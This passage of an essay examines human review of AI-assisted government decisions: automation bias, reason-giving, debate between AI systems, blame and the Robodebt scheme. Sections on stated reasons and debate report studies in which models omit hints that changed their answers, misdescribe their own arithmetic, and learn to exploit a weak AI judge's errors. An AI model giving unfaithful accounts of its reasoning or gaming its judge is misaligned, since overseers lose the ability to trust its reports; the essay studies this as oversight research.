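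The radiologists were also better at the task than the software, and Vaccaro and colleagues would expect the combination to do well in that situation. Of the confirmed clots, 15 percent had been found by a radiologist and missed by the software. The software did better in a different set of 3,316 patients. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reports that it missed 23 of 717 clots, while the attending radiologists missed 60. Software did much worse on lung nodules. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, it disagreed with the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist agreed with the report in all but two. Even within one branch of medicine, whether a person improves on the machine depends on the product, the task and the staff, so an agency can't settle the question for its own office by citing a study from somewhere else.

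### How checking weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may skip the file altogether or search it less thoroughly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes research on where radiologists look when they read mammograms with AI. When the AI failed to mark a lesion, they searched less and paused less often, and lesions went undetected. When the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists using it correctly recognized 39 percent of healthy scans, compared with 21 percent without it. A problem the AI misses seems to be more dangerous than a false alarm, since an alarm gives the reader something to examine.

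People do not always show automation bias. In three experiments, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants predictions about teachers' performance and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, perhaps because the scandal had made them wary.

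Selective adherence might not show up in an agency's accuracy figures. A reviewer might correct 40 percent of wrongful refusals overall, but 50 percent for one group and 20 percent for another. An auditor would have to calculate *c* and *w* separately for each group to notice the difference.

Workload also matters, although its effect is hard to separate from learning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags lung clots. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12 percent in the second. Over the study period, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the researchers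 can't tell which. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

The same study shows why a forum can learn so little from a low override rate. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8 percent of alerts agreed with the software's positive findings 81 percent of the time, and so did those who did it for 45 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the software and the second was examining it closely. If that is right, an auditor who saw only the agreement rate could not tell a radiologist who ignored the alerts from one who studied them.

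Speed targets give a reviewer a reason to agree, because an override usually takes longer to justify than an approval. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval can make deference a rational habit. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), he studied how such habits form by comparing a chatbot that gave people instructions for doing a task, one that gave only the answer, and one that gave both. He reports that people came to rely more on the formats that included direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

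Spatola's article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a chatbot task is very different from work in a benefits office. But if the pattern carries over, a trial period could be misleading, because an agency that tests its reviewers in the first week would measure how well they check before months of good answers had made them less careful.

Boredom probably makes this worse as systems improve. Suppose a reviewer takes 15 minutes to check a file and catches 40 percent of errors. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, she makes one correction for every 12.5 hours of checking. If it is right 99 percent of the time, she makes one for every 62.5 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* likewise argues that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as errors become rarer.

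For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were short and used volunteers, whereas a reviewer in an agency might do such work every day, with somebody's income depending on the result.

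Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers began using AI to detect polyps. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, and the doctors were also performing more colonoscopies in the later period, so the AI may not account for the whole drop. A loss of skill may not harm a patient whose doctor always has the AI running, but it weakens the agency's check on the AI, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is also less likely to notice the ones the AI misses.

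Public pressure does not reliably make officials check more carefully. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed. Voters can remove judges from office, and the judges seem to have responded by choosing the decision that was easier to defend.

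### What might keep reviewers effective

One remedy is to plant errors. Airports have done this for years, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reports them. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. A benefits agency could plant wrongful refusals in a reviewer's queue and withdraw them before any letter went out. The reviewer would then have more errors to find, and the agency could measure *c* directly.

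The measurement covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. Staff can easily invent a payslip with a misread figure, but the subtle mistakes of a system that reasons better than they do are harder to invent, though staff could reuse ones found on appeal. Planted errors also don't measure *w*. For that, reviewers would need to check a great many claims that the agency already knows the system decided correctly. If they overturned 4 out of 1,000, the agency could conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.1 and 1 percent. When the system is 99 percent accurate, reviewers help only if *w* is below 0.4 percent, so the agency still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were helping.

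Regular practice without AI might preserve reviewers' skills. Pilots, who rely heavily on autopilots, offer a partial test. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' hands-on control had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of where the plane was and what came next. Reviewing a benefits claim is nearly all thinking of that sort, so it may be the kind of skill that needs the most practice.

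Practicing on live cases harms some claimants. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 percent of eligible claimants and the system wrongly refuses 2 percent, then using 500 eligible people's claims for practice will lead to 30 wrongful refusals instead of 10. Practicing on closed files avoids this, and the agency can tell the caseworker afterward whether she was right, feedback that most experiments left out. But the agency has to pay her for hours that produce no decisions, and a manager with a speed target will be tempted to cancel those hours.

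A reviewer can also record her own decision before she sees the machine's, so that she searches the whole file without a hint about where to look. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that made them answer first. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when they got the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. For an agency, the main drawback is that judging a case independently takes as long as deciding it from scratch, so the system saves no labor. Deciding first also doesn't solve the flood officer's problem, because she still has to choose between her forecast and the machine's when they differ. The method probably makes most sense for rare and grave decisions, such as removing a child from a family, where the agency can send every disagreement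 to a second official.

The arithmetic supports targeted review most strongly. Some participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops suggested it unprompted, preferring to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. Wharton recommends choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, even over AI that is uniformly reliable, because people then know where to look. The benefits agency might send a caseworker every claim with irregular earnings and let the system handle claims with fixed salaries on its own. Little experimental evidence supports such a division of labor. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided subtasks between people and AI in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

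Flags fail when a system is confidently wrong. In the example with 100 flagged claims, the other 900 contain 20 errors that nobody looks for. An agency can estimate their number by checking a random sample, but it would have to open about 45 unflagged files to expect to find one. It also makes sense to look at totals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish overseeing single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many cases and leads to changes in the system itself. A caseworker reviewing one shift worker's refusal may find the projected income plausible, but an analyst who sees that refusals among shift workers have doubled has reason to doubt them all and can have the formula corrected.

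All of these methods work only if someone can eventually establish the right answer. Nobody can do that for the pension and flood-defense advice discussed earlier, so *c* and *w* have no agreed values, and no one can show whether an official's review improves or reduces accuracy.

### Nominal review and the right to contest

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring human review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these systems and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. The requirement then makes a faulty or unjust system look acceptable, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the last word. The agency can also blame that official when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues, who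 are more optimistic about oversight in general, likewise warn of an illusion of control in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. This requirement fits the evidence on judges and on weakened checking, because a policy stating that a person makes the final decision would reveal none of those failures. It would also stop a vendor from treating the reviewer as a substitute for testing. An agency could find the standard hard to meet for a very accurate system, because measuring *w* takes so many cases. The agency might then have to admit that it cannot show that review adds anything, and defend the system on its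 own record.

One reply is that review is meant to let people contest decisions about themselves, as well as to improve accuracy. Suppose the 99 percent accurate system decides 1,000 claims, and 40 of the people it refuses appeal, including 6 of the 10 it got wrong. The official who hears the appeals grants all 6, but also grants 8 from people who were not eligible. The agency now has two fewer correct decisions than if it had allowed no appeals. Many people would still keep the appeals, partly because wrongful refusals are worse than wrongful payments. Appeals also let claimants present facts that were never in the file and object to the rule itself, for instance by saying that one busy month is a foolish basis for projecting a year's income. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect such objections, because it only measures whether the rules were applied correctly.

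It would be hard to defend routine sign-off with this reply. The warehouse worker never meets the caseworker who approved his refusal, and her approval gives him no chance to object. Contestability supports an appeal to someone with the time to hear him and the authority to change the result. Green could accept that and still oppose a signature on every file. But appeals help only the people who bring them, and in this example 4 of the 10 people wrongly refused never did. A claimant who does appeal also needs someone who can tell him what the refusal was based on, so that he can argue against it.

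## Giving reasons for decisions that people cannot work out themselves

Reasons let the warehouse worker correct a mistake by producing his other payslips, but courts and voters need reasons too. A court has to decide whether the agency applied the law and considered only what the law allows. It can rarely tell from the outcome alone, because an agency can refuse an ineligible person for an illegal reason, such as her religion. Voters have to judge officials' aims, including whether the agency tries harder to prevent fraud or hardship, and they can't do that from a list of payments.

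### Why good results may not be enough

The philosopher John Danaher calls government that runs on computer algorithms "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he worries that people can no longer follow public decisions, not that machines will seize power. He argues that a procedure has the right to coerce people only if they can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even when it improves them.

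Danaher models this on an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the knowledgeable, or "epistocracy". If political questions have right answers and some people are better at finding them, anyone who cares only about outcomes should want those people in charge. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks a government must justify coercion in terms that the people it coerces can understand.

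Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject Danaher's premise that procedures also matter in themselves. Danaher replies that this person would have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. But he also rejects judging a procedure by its fairness alone, so he would weigh the loss of understanding against the benefits of an algorithm. Those benefits can be large, as when an algorithm finds tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and he doesn't recommend simply resisting such systems.

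He wants more than a rough rationale. Taxpayers, for example, should be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out likely evaders, if not every detail. He doubts that judicial review would achieve this. A court would need experts to explain the algorithm and would seldom feel able to challenge them, so the experts would end up in charge.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governments owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the person whose request they refuse. Citizens authorize officials to use power, so they must be able to tell whether officials are using it properly. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passerby to pick up some litter, the passerby cannot tell whether he is a constable or a busybody, and Lazar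 concludes that the town has given the constables no authority. His standard is that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to establish that power is being used legitimately. An agency can often meet it by explaining the system as a whole, as long as it could explain a particular decision on request. Other philosophers reject this standard and hold that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people cannot tell that it is.

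One objection is that most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Government often lacks all three. For example, the bail research described earlier could estimate how jailed defendants as a group would have behaved if released, but not what any one of them would have done.

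Lazar also compares a community that follows a system it cannot understand to a person who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. The comparison seems unfair when the system has a tested record, because doing well by following it is not luck. The comparison applies better to the system's aims, because a good record at preventing overpayments gives citizens no reason to accept that preventing overpayments should come first.

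*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a less demanding standard, under which people need reasons "or credible substitutes for them" but need not be able to dissect every output. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on who is asking, because one that satisfies an auditor may be useless to an applicant.

### Officials also invent reasons

People don't always know why they decided something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. An official who refuses an application because the applicant annoyed her may likewise cite a missing form and believe that was the reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) points out that nobody can verify that the reasons a disability claims examiner states are the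 ones that moved her, and that she may not know either. If governments accept this from people, it may seem unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

Lazar replies that a public explanation has to show which procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and whether they had the authority to decide. It doesn't have to report anyone's private thoughts. A court can check all of those things against the file. Stating reasons also constrains the agency, because American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. If the official cites a missing form and the form is in the file, a court may well overturn the refusal, whatever her real motive was.

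An agency can probably owe people reasons for an AI system's decisions even if it can't describe everything that happens inside the system. But invented reasons are a bigger problem with AI, because a language model can write a plausible justification for any refusal in seconds, and the same hidden flaw may affect every applicant in the country. One advantage of AI is that an agency can change a single fact in a file and run the system again to see whether the decision changes, which it can't do with an official who has already seen the case.

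### What a refused applicant needs to know

Suppose a café owner applies for a permit to put tables on the sidewalk, and the city's system refuses. The city could tell her four different things:

- **The rule applied.** Tables must leave a clear walkway six feet wide.
- **The factors that mattered.** According to the city's map, the sidewalk is eleven feet wide. Her tables would take up six feet and leave five.
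- **What would change the result.** The system would approve a plan that took up five feet.
- **Evidence that the system is reliable.** Auditors rechecked 1,000 of its decisions and found 980 correct.

To appeal, she mainly needs to know the rule and the factors. If she knows the width the system used, she can measure the sidewalk and find that it is now thirteen feet wide, since the city widened it after drawing the map. Her lawyer can answer the rule by pointing out that the ordinance requires only five feet on side streets.

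Knowing what would change the result helps her reapply, but it could also mislead her. If she buys smaller tables, she gives up a foot of seating she was entitled to, and the map stays wrong for her neighbors. This kind of explanation helps an appeal more when it is about something that should not affect the decision. If the system would have approved the same plan from an applicant with a different surname, she has a strong case. Lazar recommends such tests for discrimination but warns that a system can infer race from other details, so changing one entry may not reveal the discrimination.

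The audit helps her least, because she may be one of the 20 applicants in 1,000 whose cases the system got wrong. It is more useful to a city council deciding whether to keep the system. The official who hears her appeal might reasonably presume that the system is right, but should drop that presumption given the evidence from the tape measure.

The balance changes when the system can predict things that nobody in the office can. Suppose the ordinance forbids tables that would "unreasonably obstruct" pedestrians. The system predicts dangerous crowding on eleven evenings a year, and its predictions are better than those of the city's engineers. The owner can still correct a fact, such as by pointing out that the theater across the street has closed. She can also argue that eleven evenings a year is not unreasonable, and the city must then defend its view that it is. But she cannot check how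 the system combined thousands of observations into a prediction.

Evidence of the system's reliability becomes part of her appeal, and she needs to know how well it predicts crowding outside small cafés on narrow streets, not just its average accuracy across the city. Lazar would also have the city show whether the result is robust, meaning whether a slight change in the data, or a different model that is just as accurate, would have reversed it. If counting 1 percent fewer pedestrians turns the refusal into an approval, the city has a weak basis for refusing her.

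### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Reviewers might also use explanations to spot mistakes. Gaube and colleagues include explainability among the factors that "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight, but experiments give this only limited support. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model and showed some of them how the model calculated its answer. The people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no clear difference to how well people and AI performed together.

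Language models write more persuasive explanations than those older systems did. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in a study of 308 people that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

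Sources and contradictions give a reader something to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with mazes, where explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the explanations made checking a route much easier than solving the maze. So a reviewer in the permit office would probably benefit from seeing "sidewalk width: eleven feet, from the city map", which she can verify. A well-written paragraph about pedestrian flow might only make her more likely to agree. These participants were mostly members of the public doing short tasks, and an experienced permit officer might read such a paragraph more skeptically.

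### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An explanation can be easy to check and still misdescribe what produced the decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

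Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Similarly, a model used in government might refuse an application because of a caseworker's note that the applicant "seems dishonest", but cite only his earnings.

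Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Later in 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test with hints too complicated to use without working through them, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. In December OpenAI researchers reported that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly easy to monitor through their written reasoning, and that longer reasoning made this easier.

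This is less reassuring about prejudice than about complicated mistakes. A model has to work through a long earnings calculation, so an error in it will probably show, but a foreign-sounding name can influence the model without any such working. Newer models have replaced those that Chen and colleagues tested, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. An agency can still run a version of the test itself, by deleting the caseworker's note or changing the name and seeing whether the decision changes. Caputo suggests something similar, along with checking every piece of evidence that an explanation cites against the file.

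### Letting two systems argue

A judge who can't assess an expert's argument alone may do better after hearing another expert attack it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using AI this way, with two equally capable systems defending opposite answers and a less expert judge picking the winner. The judge doesn't have to follow either argument in full, because each debater has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the other's. In the café case, one system might predict crowding on eleven evenings, and the other might reply that nine of those predictions assume the theater is open. An official who knows nothing about crowd modeling can check that assumption by calling the theater.

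The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Irving and colleagues first tried it with an image-recognition program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters chose them.

Tests with people followed, mostly using questions about a story that the judge could not read. Very short debates did not help. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could quote from the story, and judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and accuracy rose from 60 percent without help to 88 percent for human judges, and from 48 to 76 percent for weaker AI judges.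 But these debaters supplied information that the judge lacked. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on questions with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An official can usually read the file but lacks the ability to assess it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. People without expertise chose a statement before and after the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that questioned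 a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so part of the rise could have come from people dropping a wrong first impression without learning much. A final score of 57.6 percent would also be a poor basis for refusing anyone a permit. Two other results are more useful to an agency. When the researchers combined several people's separate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. And people who had heard a debate and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. An agency could therefore act on confident judgments and send the rest to someone else. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

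AI judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop may have been due to chance. In another test, Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then made them agree on an answer in groups of three. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion. An agency that wants to replace the human judge with a cheaper model would have to test that particular model first.

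Debate can fail in other ways. Two copies of the same model may share a mistake, so neither points it out. A dishonest debater can make an argument too long and complicated for the honest one to find the flaw in time. Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Training it against a critic largely prevented this, but without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

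Carro and colleagues also chose questions with one correct answer. A council could learn from a debate what problems eleven crowded evenings a year would cause, but not whether a livelier street is worth them.

### Making agencies easier to scrutinize

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, thinks AI could make government easier to understand. Since 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads, American agencies have taken on technical work that judges and legislators can't follow. They responded by checking procedure, such as whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Over time the procedure became hard to follow too. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

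Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand why an agency made a decision and who is responsible for it. AI could make this cheaper. A legislator's staff could ask a system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the result would change under different ones. A person refused disability benefits could receive an individual letter instead of a standard form. Caputo's sample letter explains that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, lists jobs the claimant could still do, and describes the evidence that would win an appeal. The letter covers the rule, the factors and what would change the result, but not whether the system is reliable.

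His legal proposals deal mostly with reliability. Agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases, and it would form part of the record that courts review. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, test results, changes and known weaknesses, and name the officials responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers actually use their discretion.

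A second proposal covers updates. Suppose the city retrains its permit system and approvals fall from 70 to 50 percent. Applicants now face a different rule, even though the ordinance hasn't changed. Caputo would require the city to announce a change of that size, explain its expected effects and update the dossier.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and an independent body had verified this. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. Caputo prefers this to making agencies translate each AI output into conventional reasons, which he thinks would encourage them to invent plausible ones. When values conflict, he wants AI only to set out the options and who would gain or lose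 from each, not to settle the conflict.

Caputo acknowledges the objection that his proposal only adds procedure. A judge who cannot evaluate a railroad rate checks that the commission kept a record. Similarly, a judge who cannot evaluate an AI system would check that the agency had it audited, which adds paperwork without improving the judge's understanding. Caputo replies that an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the complexity of government. He concedes that his proposal fails if audit costs grow just as fast. He also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's actual reasoning, which nobody can do with an official's.

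The reply about cost is reasonable, but cheap audits may not be informative, especially where nobody can establish the right answer. Even a good audit of the permit system wouldn't tell the café owner that the refusal of her permit depended on an old map. She needs an accurate letter for that. Deferring to audits would therefore work best if people also had a separate right to know the facts used in their own cases.

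Danaher noted that if every citizen had an AI assistant to explain the systems that govern them, most would depend on whoever supplied it, because they could not build or check it themselves. Caputo sees a similar risk when an agency runs the chatbot that explains its own proposals, since the agency could emphasize the benefits and play down the drawbacks. He would require the chatbot to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and have an independent body check samples of its answers. Legislators could also use a system from a different supplier to examine the same record, so that the answers they get at least would not depend on what the agency chose to emphasize.

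## Who takes the blame when automated decisions cause harm

Once a forum has heard an agency's reasons, it may impose consequences. After a harmful automated decision, the forum can go wrong by blaming someone who had little control over the system or by finding nobody to blame.

### Crumple zones and sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system causes harm, its human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

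One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

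Certification rules can almost guarantee that the human operator takes the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed over control, and the confused crew stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. By that standard the autopilot had worked correctly, so only the pilots could be at fault. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports focused on the crew.

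In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was also partly at fault because she had been looking down. But prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, describes the opposite failure in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines an "accountability sink" as an arrangement that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. An airline clerk who turns a passenger away did not write the policy and cannot change it, and the passenger never meets anyone who can. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies adds that a sink must keep the affected person's response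 from changing how the system works.

Davies does not think every accountability sink is bad. A judge who follows the written law also lets a rule decide, and most people want her to. A sink is harmful when complaints cannot reach anyone who can change the rule.

The two ideas predict opposite results from the same failure. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 300 shift workers. If Elish's pattern holds, the agency will discipline the caseworkers whose names are on the approvals. If Davies's holds, the caseworkers will say they followed the system, the manager will say she bought a certified product, the supplier will say it met the specification, and the inquiry will end without holding anyone responsible. Fixing one problem can cause the other. Making a named caseworker answer for every refusal closes the accountability sink but may create a moral crumple zone.

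Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden, well-publicized accident in which an operator seems to have had the chance to step in. None formed around the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it was malfunctioning, and by the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Administrative harm is also usually slow, and people learn of it by letter, so a sink seems more likely than a crumple zone.

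### Experiments on delegation and punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people escape punishment by letting someone else decide. They divided 920 students in Zurich among seven versions of a game in which groups of four split 20 points. The first player could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a partner and one each to the other two. In most versions, he could also let the partner choose. In versions that allowed punishment, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

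In the main version, with 144 students, a first player who chose the unfair split himself received 4.27 punishment points on average. If he delegated and the partner chose the unfair split, he received only 1.31 and the partner 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since only 17 percent delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 percent when somebody could. When another group played ten rounds, delegation became more common, but the people on the losing side did not start punishing it more.

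Another version, with 132 students, replaced the partner with a computerized die that had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. Players who delegated to the die received an average of 2.98 punishment points when it chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. So players could shift some of the blame onto a die that nobody could punish, but less than they could onto a person.

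*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found a different pattern when the delegate made unintentional mistakes. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's earnings. The delegate was a fellow participant for about half of them and a program with the same error rate for the rest. The person whose earnings were at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

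Participants gave small rewards even for failures, so blame here means a smaller reward. In the human group, decision-makers who failed by themselves got €0.73 and those whose human delegate failed got €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. In the machine group, those who failed by themselves got €0.85 and those whose machine failed got €1.30. That difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether delegating to a machine shifted more blame than delegating to a person. Participants did not take much advantage of the reduced blame. They delegated to the machine 56 percent of the time and to a person 46 percent, a difference that could also be chance.

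The two results may be consistent, because the partner in Zurich had chosen to be selfish, which made him an obvious target, while the German delegates had only got a puzzle wrong. A benefits system's error looks more like the delegates' mistake. But a real director also sets the system's aims and decides how much to test it, and neither experiment included similar responsibilities.

In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that people who received an unfair share punished both the person who had decided on it and a spokesperson who only announced it. A caseworker whose name is on an automated refusal letter is in much the same position as the spokesperson.

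Studies of how much people blame professionals who follow or reject an algorithm's advice have produced conflicting results. In 2024 Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy published two survey experiments, run on three representative American samples, about judges who took or refused such advice. Overall, people blamed the judge about equally either way, and advice from an algorithm affected blame no more than advice from other sources.

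In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 people judged a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50 percent when the AI had missed it too, though the difference between 50 and 56 could be chance. When people were also told that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73 percent to about half. People seem to judge a doctor's decision to overrule an AI partly by how accurate they think the AI is.

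### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had truthfully reported no income. Unless she could find her old payslips, the agency sent her a debt notice. According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, the government wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people.

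Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. According to the *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), senior official Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. That same year, members of an appeals tribunal began ruling against the method in individual cases. In a clear example of the broken link Davies describes, the agency accepted those rulings without appealing to a higher level, where they would have become public, and kept sending notices to everyone else.

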